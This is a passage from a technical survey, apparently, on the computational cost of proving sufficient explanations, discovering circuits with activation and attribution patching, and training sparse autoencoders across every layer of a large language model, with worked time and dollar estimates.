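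The last two rows also use a weaker definition of an explanation. On large networks the verifier often reaches its time limit, which was 60 seconds per query in these tests. Methods usually then keep the pixel in the explanation, which is safe but makes the explanation too large. De Palma and colleagues instead mark the pixel as undecided and let it vary in later queries. Those queries cover a larger region, so exceptions are easier to find. The pixels with known exceptions and the undecided pixels together still form a proven sufficient reason. Under the usual definition, FaVeX took more than seven hours per photograph on the largest network and found no exceptions, so it could not show that any pixel was necessary.

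Another way to save time is to verify a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike, producing a smaller network that outputs a range containing the original's output. A proof for the merged network therefore also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In their toy example, with one of three features fixed, the merged network gives the losing class 4 to 28 points and the winning class 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so they prove nothing. Separating one neuron again narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the fixed feature is sufficient for the prediction. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for images of handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for images of traffic signs.

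The same experiments tested Anchors, a popular sampling method that looks for features that are sufficient with high probability. It took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were truly sufficient for only 25 per cent of digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. This is consistent with the method's aim of high probability, but users shouldn't assume that the pixels it selects guarantee the network's classification.

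*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) needs only one solver call per explanation. The solver proves that the given input can't belong to another class, and a technique called *Craig interpolation* uses the proof to derive a more general condition that still guarantees the class. The condition can relate features to each other, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Each explanation took 0.04 seconds for a heart-attack model with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and about 10 seconds for a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons.

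But most of the computation in this method goes into making the explanation readable. A typical condition for one heart patient contained 51 inequalities, which few doctors would read. Reducing them to about four took 17 seconds, and full simplification ran out of time for the other two models in the study.

Labbaf and colleagues' approach also scales poorly with depth, because each layer multiplies the number of on/off cases. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore give the solver a list of which neurons are on and off for the input being explained. The solver can use this list as a hint about which case to try first, which sped up their computations by orders of magnitude. It can also fix some neurons in their current state, which removes the cases where those neurons switch, but the explanation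 then holds only for inputs that leave them in that state. To choose which neurons to leave free, the program finds a similar input that the network classifies differently and looks for neurons that switch between the two. They tested this on networks with up to 14 layers.

Checking for only one wrong class can also save queries. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, consider a stop sign, which a car must never mistake for a 60 km/h sign. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that mistake. It then looks for the longest run from the top of the list that can vary by $\epsilon$ without the 60 km/h class scoring higher than the stop class. If a run is safe, every shorter one is too, so the tool can use binary search, which takes about 10 queries for 1,000 pixels instead of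 1,000. The proof doesn't cover other classes, so the network could still mistake the stop sign for a "no passing" sign.

### The distance to a language model

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has 17.2 million parameters, and the example model has about 470 times as many. For a verifier, the number of neurons matters more than the number of parameters. The example model has 32 blocks, each with 14,336 neurons in its main hidden layer, and it computes their outputs again for every token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about 460 million neuron outputs, 2,000 times as many as in the largest image network.

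Besides its size, the example model's design and its text input make guarantees harder. The tests by De Palma and colleagues cover only networks with ReLU neurons, which become linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off. The example model uses a smooth activation function and multiplies activations together, so splitting into cases doesn't make it linear. Text also has no natural equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. If one token may be anything in the model's vocabulary, there are about 128,000 possible prompts, and running them all takes 2.8 hours. With two free tokens, it takes about 41 years.

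### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

Trained networks might be much easier to explain than the networks used in the hardness proofs. Those networks encode puzzles, and nobody trains networks like them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Industrial solvers also handle very large scheduling and circuit-design problems that are NP-hard in general.

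Unless P equals NP, no tool can be fast and exact on every network, so a supplier who promises this is mistaken. The problem is already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, though depth seems to make it harder. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, finding small changes is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if the weights have limited precision. But we can't tell from these results how long explaining one particular trained network will take.

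Measured times are better evidence on that point, although a time limit on each query kept them down. On handwritten digits, FaVeX took 21 seconds with 20 neurons and 74 minutes with roughly 230,000. The time grew only about 200-fold while the number of neurons grew about 10,000-fold, which is far from exponential and seems to support the objection. But with the time limit, the verifier left many pixels undecided. The average explanation for the large network contained 457 of the 784 pixels, including 249 undecided ones. The two larger networks had also been specially trained to be easier to verify.

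So trained networks are easier to analyze than the worst case, but current tools can't finish an exact analysis of networks hundreds of times smaller than the example model. Faster verifiers will raise this limit, but anyone who needs a guarantee for a language model today has to ask an easier question.

### Easier questions with provable answers

If only a few things can vary, a program can try every combination. Suppose the bank describes each applicant to the example model in a fixed text with ten yes/no facts. The verdict is whichever of "approve" and "refuse" is more likely. Running all 1,024 versions of this prompt takes 82 seconds, and the stored results are enough to answer every question in this section exactly for every applicant, including the smallest sufficient reason and the Shapley values. The guarantee no longer holds if the bank changes the wording or the model. With 20 facts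 the runs take 23 hours, which is still practical for a one-time computation.

Limiting the size of the change works similarly. For a prompt of 50 sentences, there are 20,875 ways to remove one, two or three of them. Testing them all takes 28 minutes and either finds the smallest removal that changes the answer or proves that no removal of up to three sentences does. Allowing a fourth sentence would take 5.6 hours, about 12 times as long, and there is probably no general way to avoid such growth. Ordyniak and colleagues show that even for plain lists of if-then rules, looking only for small changes is unlikely to make the problem tractable, and a neural network can encode any such list.

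A statistical guarantee is often good enough. Suppose a quick method proposes five sentences as sufficient. The service keeps them fixed, fills the rest of the prompt with random replacements 300 times, and gets the same answer every time. If more than 1 per cent of replacements changed the answer, the chance of seeing no change in 300 runs would be below 5 per cent, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The test takes 24 seconds. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 runs, or 4 minutes. The size of the network affects the time per run but not the number of runs needed. The guarantee holds only for the kind of replacements used, and the service must choose the five sentences before it draws the test runs.

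The remaining option is to change the model. If the weights of a linear classifier are rounded to small whole numbers, a program can easily count how many possible applicants reach each total score by adding one feature at a time. With 200 yes-or-no features worth up to 100 points each, there are $2^{200}$ possible applicants but only 20,001 possible totals to track. If a decision tree or an additive model predicts defaults about as well as the network, the bank can use it instead and get exact answers to most of these questions with almost no computation.

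### When a guarantee is worth its price

At \$2 per GPU-hour, a verified explanation from the largest image network costs about \$3.60, and one GPU produces 13 a day. For Labbaf and colleagues' heart-attack model, 10 million explanations would take 111 hours. A team with a small network and tabular data therefore hardly needs to consider the cost of a proof, though it should budget for simplifying the result. For larger networks, whether a proof is worth the cost depends on how people will use the explanation.

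A guarantee is valuable when someone will rely on the explanation holding whatever else changes. An applicant who hears that income and a guarantor are enough for approval may cancel an insurance policy or take on another debt, and can fairly complain if the bank then refuses the loan. A developer looking for the cause of an error will test the explanation anyway, and so loses only a few minutes to an occasional false lead. In cases between these two, the bank can compare the price of the proof with the expected loss without it. If 1 in 100 unproven explanations is wrong and each wrong one costs \$500 to put right, a proof that prevents these errors is worth up to \$5 per explanation.

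The proof must also cover the changes that occur in practice. A guarantee that a 6 per cent change in any pixel's brightness cannot alter the verdict is of little use if the danger is a sticker on the sign or heavy rain. Before paying for the computation, a buyer should ask for the exact region in which the explanation holds and check whether last year's errors would have fallen inside it. Most solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results, so a proof can fail to apply to an input very close to the decision boundary. Kolárik and colleagues note that reasoning about rounded numbers is much harder.

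A correct explanation is also not worth computing if nobody can use it. A list of 457 out of 784 pixels gives a person almost no idea why the network classified the image as a seven. It's therefore sensible to compute proven explanations for ten typical inputs first, and show them to the people who will have to act on them, before deciding whether to compute the rest.

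## Finding the part of a model behind one behaviour

A proven sufficient reason can show that the name of a city fixes the example model's answer, but not where in the network "Barcelona" leads to "Spain". Developers need to know this to repair an error or to check that the model works the same way on other prompts, so they look for a circuit, the part of the network that accounts for one behaviour.

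*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that many researchers follow. The researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a number that measures it, and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they run many replacement experiments to remove every piece that the behaviour doesn't need. These experiments use almost all the computation, and the amount depends mainly on how finely the network is divided.

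Each of the example model's 32 layers contains 32 *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and one *MLP block*, a multilayer perceptron that processes each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*, which all later heads and blocks read from.

### Replacing one activation at a time

*Activation patching* compares two prompts of equal length. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use one that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that gives the city as Beijing. A program runs the Beijing prompt and stores its activations. It then reruns the Barcelona prompt many times, each time overwriting a single activation with its stored counterpart, and records how much less likely "Spain" becomes. If $n$ is the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of "Spain", its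 effect is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}}\big),$$

where $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the Barcelona prompt and $x^{\text{noise}}$ the Beijing prompt. Suppose that overwriting the activation at the token "Barcelona" has a large effect in layer 5 and none in layer 25. By layer 25, the model must have moved what it needs to another token.

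Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros, but Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a second prompt, because zeros can put the network into a state that no real prompt produces.

Every replacement takes one forward pass. If the program patches the residual stream after each layer at each position of a 1,000-token prompt, it needs $32 \times 1{,}000 = 32{,}000$ passes, or 43 minutes. Smaller units take far longer:

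| Unit | Number of replacements | Time on one GPU | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 | 43 minutes | $1.40 |
| Attention head | 32 × 32 × 1,000 ≈ 1 million | 23 hours | $46 |
| Neuron in an MLP block | 32 × 14,336 × 1,000 ≈ 459 million | 14 months | $20,000 |

Reusing activations, as with occlusion, cuts these times to about a quarter, because a replacement leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, as well as those at earlier tokens. These times are for a single pair of prompts, but a circuit should explain a behaviour on many prompts. Patching the layers for 100 pairs takes 71 hours without reuse.

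Like occlusion, patching can miss components that do the same job. If two heads can each supply the name of the country, overwriting either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

### Testing every connection

Knowing which components matter doesn't show which of them pass information to which. For that, a program has to test connections. Because every component reads from the residual stream, each one has a direct connection to every later one. Before layer $l$ there are $33(l-1)$ heads and blocks. Each of the 32 heads in layer $l$ reads from all of these, and the MLP block reads from them and from the 32 heads in its own layer. The total is

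$$\sum_{l=1}^{32}\big[32\cdot 33(l-1) + 33(l-1) + 32\big] = 541{,}168.$$

Testing every connection, with one pass for each, takes 12 hours and costs \$24. Researchers often count an attention head's three kinds of input (its queries, keys and values) separately. There would then be up to 1.6 million connections, and testing them would take up to 35 hours.

ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, works from the output back towards the input. It overwrites one connection at a time with its value from the second prompt. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ the circuit so far, it removes the connection for good when

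$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the user sets the threshold $\tau$. The 12 hours are an upper limit, because a component that has lost all its outgoing connections needs no further tests. But extra GPUs speed up ACDC much less than they speed up plain patching, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

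The 1,000 tokens are more likely to be 50 prompts of 20 tokens each than one long prompt. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections for this behaviour, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers that run a known program, it performed poorly when it overwrote connections with activations from a second prompt but recovered the exact circuit when it overwrote them with zeros. It also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Someone studying an unknown circuit can't tell in advance which settings will work, and trying five of them on the example model takes up to 60 hours.

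### Estimating all the effects at once

*Attribution patching* replaces the long series of experiments with one gradient computation. Let $a$ be an activation on the Barcelona prompt and $a'$ the same activation on the Beijing prompt. If we treat $\mathcal{L}$ as a function of this activation alone, its Taylor expansion around $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(a') = \mathcal{L}(a) + (a'-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

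Activation patching measures exactly $\mathcal{L}(a') - \mathcal{L}(a)$. Dropping the higher-order terms gives the estimate

$$\hat I(n) = (a'-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. On the example model this takes $0.08 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.32$ seconds, which is 8,000 times faster than patching every layer activation. Scoring all 459 million neuron activations takes the same three passes.

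*Edge attribution patching* extends the idea to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. The multiplications for all 541,168 connections add only about 0.02 seconds.

### Where the estimate fails

The approximation assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

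Attention weights often *saturate*, which means a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, so a slight change makes almost no difference. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose $s$ is 6 on the Barcelona prompt and $-2$ on the Beijing prompt. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, about 45 times too small.

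The other situation is *cancellation*. A head can raise the probability of an answer directly and lower it indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is $+1.00$ and the indirect effect is $-0.95$, so the total effect is 0.05. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct both errors in a version called AtP\*. For saturation, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less time than two forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the indirect route stops it from cancelling out the direct one. On the example model, the 32 extra backward passes take 5.1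 seconds and the whole method about 5.6, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves the number of backward passes.

AtP\* was tested on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer passes than any of the sampling or grouping methods tested, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Most of the improvement for attention heads came from correcting the attention weights. The cancellation fix found a few neurons that the plain method had ranked far too low, but it helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because effects rarely cancel in the same way on all of them. AtP\* was only slightly less effective on a random pair of prompts than on matched ones. The comparison covers few behaviours because checking the answers requires the exhaustive patching that the method is meant to avoid.

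Another correction applies integrated gradients along the path from one prompt to the other. In the saturation example, five equal steps give an estimated drop of 0.94, close to the true 0.88. Five steps on the example model take about 1.4 seconds.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this correction on connections. It uses 17 small transformers whose circuits are known, all far smaller than the example model, and counts the connections each method wrongly added or left out. Plain edge attribution patching made 3.61 errors on average and took 33.7 seconds per circuit. The version with integrated gradients made 2.98 errors, 17 per cent fewer, but took 49.1 seconds, about 46 per cent longer.

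A false alarm does little harm, because one ordinary patching pass exposes it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates as a filter and then patching the top-ranked components one by one, which takes 80 seconds for 1,000 components. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for any the filter missed, and calculate how large an undetected effect could still be.

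For whole layers, exact patching may be the better choice. Replacing an entire layer's activation is a bigger change than replacing one neuron's, so a straight-line estimate may be less accurate, and many projects can spare 43 minutes.

### Why the smallest circuit is out of reach

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that no fast method can always find it unless P equals NP. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a unit. A set of neurons is a *sufficient circuit* for an input if the network gives the same output with all the other neurons removed.

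The proof uses the well-known puzzle of finding a group of, say, four people in a social network who all know each other. It turns the social network into a neural network with one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron switches on only if the neurons for both friends are present, and the output neuron switches on only if six friendship neurons are active. Four people can have six friendships only if they all know each other, so a sufficient circuit with four person neurons, six friendship neurons, one input and one output exists exactly when such a group does. A fast way to decide whether a sufficient circuit of twelve neurons exists would therefore also solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard when the group can be any size.

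This network has only two hidden layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. It also remains hard when the search is restricted to small circuits. The example model has 459,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, which can form about $10^{50}$ different sets of ten. Under a standard assumption, no method's running time can grow only moderately with the size of the network, even if it is allowed to grow steeply with the size of the circuit.

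Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close in percentage terms as the user wants. They also rule out fast methods that are right with high probability, or on all but a few inputs.

They classify many related questions:

| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
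|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons transfer a behaviour? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most $k$ neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
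| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit works and has one known indispensable neuron? | P | open |
| Which neurons respond only to a given concept? | P | open |

The first row may explain why researchers often find a circuit that reproduces the model on their test prompts but fails on others. Checking whether a circuit matches the model on one input takes one run, but checking whether it matches on every input is a hard problem in itself. A program can translate the NP-complete questions into logic problems for which good solvers exist, but an efficient translation of this kind is unlikely for the global version.

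These are worst-case results, like those for explanations of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that circuits in trained networks may be easier to find, partly because of redundancy. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but it is unclear which to call the explanation. Adolfi and colleagues consider the experimental evidence so far discouraging. Every layer of a transformer contains a perceptron, so their results are relevant to searches among a language model's neurons, though less directly to searches among a few dozen attention heads.

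### Questions with fast answers

Finding neurons that respond selectively to a concept takes little computation. A program compares inputs that contain the concept with inputs that don't, and picks out the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the example model needs 2,000 passes, or 160 seconds. The activations alone don't show whether these neurons influence the output. Patching the neurons afterwards tests this, and takes one pass per neuron for each prompt.

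Checking robustness is manageable when the user has only a few components in mind. A program can test whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of ten heads by running all 1,024 combinations, which takes 82 seconds.

The remaining question with a fast answer asks for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, one that works and contains at least one component known to be indispensable. The other components may be superfluous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place this idea at the bottom of a scale with four levels, which they illustrate with a toy network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1. The components compute the following values, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1":

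$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals $x_2$. The whole network is a quasi-minimal circuit, even though $v_6$ contributes nothing, because removing $v_1$ changes the output. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is *locally minimal* because removing any one component breaks it, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. The set $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is *subset-minimal* because no smaller subset of it works. The smallest circuit is $v_1$ alone.

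A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find by binary search. The program lists all the components and removes the first half of the list. If the remaining circuit still works, it removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point in the list, removing one more component must break the circuit. That component is the indispensable one.

Greedy searches such as ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits for a similar reason. Whenever a test fails, the current circuit works but would break without the component under test. Later removals can make that component superfluous, however, and ACDC doesn't go back to check. A more thorough search repeats the sweep until no single component can go. For the example model's 541,168 connections, the times are:

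| Search | Number of tests | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 20 | 1.6 seconds |
| One greedy sweep | 541,168 | 12 hours |
| Repeated sweeps, worst case | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 370 years |
| All possible circuits | 2⁵⁴¹¹⁶⁸ | out of reach |

The circuit that binary search finds depends on the order of the list of connections. If attribution patching puts the least important connections first, the search removes those first and is more likely to end with a small circuit. The two steps together take about 2 seconds.

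According to Adolfi and colleagues, this is why greedy methods often return interesting circuits even though the ideal problem is intractable. It also explains why those circuits can contain unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs, and vary with the settings.

### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to find circuits that provably match the network on a whole region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A greedy search removes a component only if this proof succeeds.

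They compared this search with an ordinary one, which tests only sampled inputs, on four small image classifiers. The units are neurons in the handwritten-digit classifier and *filters* in the other three. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The last column gives the share of circuits from the ordinary search that stay faithful throughout the region.

| Images | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Circuit size, samples and proofs | Faithful without a proof |
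|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% |

On average, the proven circuits contained at most three or four more components than the ordinary ones, so most of the ordinary circuits were only slightly too small. The proofs took thousands of times longer. Proving a second kind of guarantee, that the circuit works whatever realistic values the rest of the network takes, took 90 minutes per circuit on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

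Hadad and colleagues also show that if adding components can never make a working circuit fail, one sweep of a greedy search produces a subset-minimal circuit, which is a stronger result than quasi-minimality. They prove that this condition holds for certain combinations of the two guarantees. In some of their experiments, the greedy circuit was provably the smallest possible, because its size matched a separately calculated lower limit. An exact answer is therefore sometimes possible for a particular small network, even though the general problem is intractable. Proving such results for a language model runs into the same obstacles as proving results about its inputs.

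### Searching without interventions

Some recent methods look for patterns in stored activations instead of patching. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, train a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all attention heads for ten short texts, five in which the behaviour occurs and five similar ones in which it doesn't. The autoencoder reduces each head's output to a code number, and the method adds a head to the circuit if many of its codes appear only when the behaviour occurs. This takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. On three behaviours with known circuits, the method usually identified the right heads and connections at least as well as ACDC.

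CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues introduced, predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression. With the activations for many inputs in a matrix $X$, it looks for the connection strengths $A$ that minimise

$$\|X - A^{\top}X\|^2 + \lambda\,\|A\|_1,$$

where later components may not influence earlier ones. The second term sets weak connections to zero, and what remains is the circuit. The method needs one forward pass per input and no backward pass.

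On the 17 small transformers, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per circuit, a third of the time that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients took. It made 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for edge attribution patching. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made fewer errors (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. The amount of computation in the regression doesn't depend on prompt length, but it grows with the square of the number of places in the network that the user includes. CircuitLasso is therefore guaranteed to be faster only when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of places.

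The saving is more useful with SAE features, because a dictionary has many more entries than a layer has heads. Two layers with 32,000 features each have about a billion possible connections between them. Yin and colleagues looked for features that made a classifier guess people's professions from their gender. On a model with 9 billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, while a method based on patching took 908. Once retrained without those features, the classifiers were about equally accurate, at 96.9 and 96.0 per cent.

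Regression detects which activations vary together, but one may not influence the other. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Patching the first feature and measuring the effect on the second would test such a link in one pass per prompt, so it makes sense to check the strongest connections this way before relying on them.

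### The hours people spend

Combining these methods makes a search on the example model quick. The following plan starts from one pair of 1,000-token prompts:

| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Score every head and neuron with AtP\* | 2 forward and 33 backward passes, plus the attention correction | 5.6 seconds |
| Patch the 1,000 top-ranked components | 1,000 forward passes | 80 seconds |
| Test the connections among the top 50 | at most 1,225 forward passes | 98 seconds |
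| Compare circuit and model on 100 new prompts | 200 forward passes | 16 seconds |

The total is about 3 minutes and 20 seconds, or 11 cents. Researchers have tested the parts separately, so the reliability of the combination is unknown, and it can still miss components that can substitute for each other. Someone then has to find out what each part of the circuit does, a step that Conmy and colleagues did not automate.

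An *attribution graph* shows, for a single prompt, which readable features influenced which others on the way to the output. Computing one requires a dictionary that covers the model's layers, often a cross-layer transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train but can be reused for every later prompt. Anthropic, whose researchers introduced these graphs in 2025, estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits in one graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At an assumed wage of \$60 an hour, three hours cost \$180, as much as 90 hours on a GPU. Fifty prompts would take one person nearly four weeks.

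A method that returns a smaller circuit can save more money than one that runs faster. Yin and colleagues' running times exclude the time people spent interpreting features. On the 9-billion-parameter model, CircuitLasso selected 59 features and the patching method selected 71. If a person needs two minutes to judge each feature, the shorter list saves 24 minutes of work, while the faster computation saves 13 minutes of GPU time. At a wage of \$60 an hour, the work saved is worth \$24, compared with 44 cents for the GPU time.

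## What it costs to interpret every layer

A circuit search starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An auditor who wants to know what else a model has learned needs readable features for the whole network. The usual approach is to train a sparse autoencoder at every *site*, a place where a team records activations. Many projects use three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after the layer. The example model then has 96 sites.

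An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Training reduces the error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ while keeping the number of active features small.

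The bill for a whole model has five items: generating the activations, storing them, training the dictionaries, labelling the features, and checking the labels. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, write the computation for the first and third items as

$$A + LT,$$

where $A$ is the compute for generating the activations once, $T$ the compute for training one dictionary, and $L$ the number of layers. With three sites per layer, the total is $A + 3LT$.

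### Generating and storing the activations

Suppose a team trains each dictionary on 4 billion tokens, as *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) did for its smallest dictionaries. Running the example model over that much text takes $2 \times (8\times10^9) \times (4\times10^9) = 6.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which is 89 hours on one GPU and costs \$180. A single run produces the activations for all 96 sites, so the formula counts $A$ only once. If the team reran the model for every dictionary, the runs would take 8,500 hours, about two and a half times as long as training the dictionaries.

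To train the dictionaries one after another from a single run, the team has to keep the activations. Each one is a list of 4,096 numbers of two bytes, or 8,192 bytes:

$$8{,}192 \times (4\times10^9)\ \text{tokens} \times 96\ \text{sites} \approx 3.1\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

The data takes up 3.1 petabytes. At an assumed \$20 per terabyte per month, storing it costs \$63,000 a month, several times the cost of all the computation for moderately sized dictionaries.

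Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless stored their activations. They calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once. For the example model, whether storage is cheaper depends on the price of disk space. Regenerating the activations for one site costs at most \$180, while renting space for that site's 33 terabytes costs \$655 a month. Storage becomes much cheaper if a team buys drives at, say, \$20 per terabyte and uses them for five years, because the same space then costs about \$11 a month.

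The team can also avoid storing activations by training all 96 dictionaries at once while the model runs. With 131,000 features each, the dictionaries and the working memory for training them take up about 1.6 terabytes. That requires at least 21 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would finish in about a week. But if a setting turns out to be wrong, the team has to generate the activations again. Lieberum and colleagues recommend training during the model run when the exact settings are known in advance or disk space is limited. They preferred stored activations because they could retrain dictionaries whenever they wanted.

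Stored activations must be shuffled before training, because tokens from the same document have similar activations and the dictionary could otherwise learn patterns in their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this became a problem at 100 terabytes. In the company's first method, every job read the entire dataset, which eventually took days. In the replacement, each job shuffles its own part of the data and distributes it across a hundred files, so each pass makes the remaining shuffles a hundred times smaller. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, three passes are enough for a petabyte. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within blocks of about a million activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would hardly improve the dictionaries, but did not test this.

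Disk read speed can also limit training. At the assumed GPU speed, training a dictionary with 131,000 features uses 31,000 tokens, or 250 megabytes, per second. Training one with 16,000 features uses 2 gigabytes per second, and the GPU sits idle if the disks can't deliver that. Lieberum and colleagues therefore had several training jobs share each stream of data.

### Training the dictionaries

Each feature is linked to all $d$ numbers of the activation twice, once in the encoder and once in the decoder, so a dictionary with $F$ features has $2dF$ parameters. At the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter, training takes $12\,dF$ FLOPs per token. For 131,072 features at each of the example model's 96 sites, the total is

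$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \times (4\times10^9) \times 96 \approx 2.5\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is 0.34 per cent of the $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP used to train the model. On one GPU it takes 3,400 hours, or almost exactly one second per feature, and costs \$6,900.

The factor of 12 is slightly too high. The totals that Ghilardi and colleagues report for their own dictionaries work out to 10, because training doesn't require gradients for the encoder's input. Real hardware may also run faster than the assumed speed, which is about a fifth of an H100's theoretical maximum. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8 per cent of their processors' theoretical speed when training dictionaries of this size. But they trained them on 8 billion tokens, which would double the computation.

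The estimate above of 36 hours per dictionary roughly agrees with a measured training time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training one SAE on 300 million tokens took about 3 hours on an H100, including the time to run the language model. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would take 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the time depends on the sizes of the model and the dictionary.

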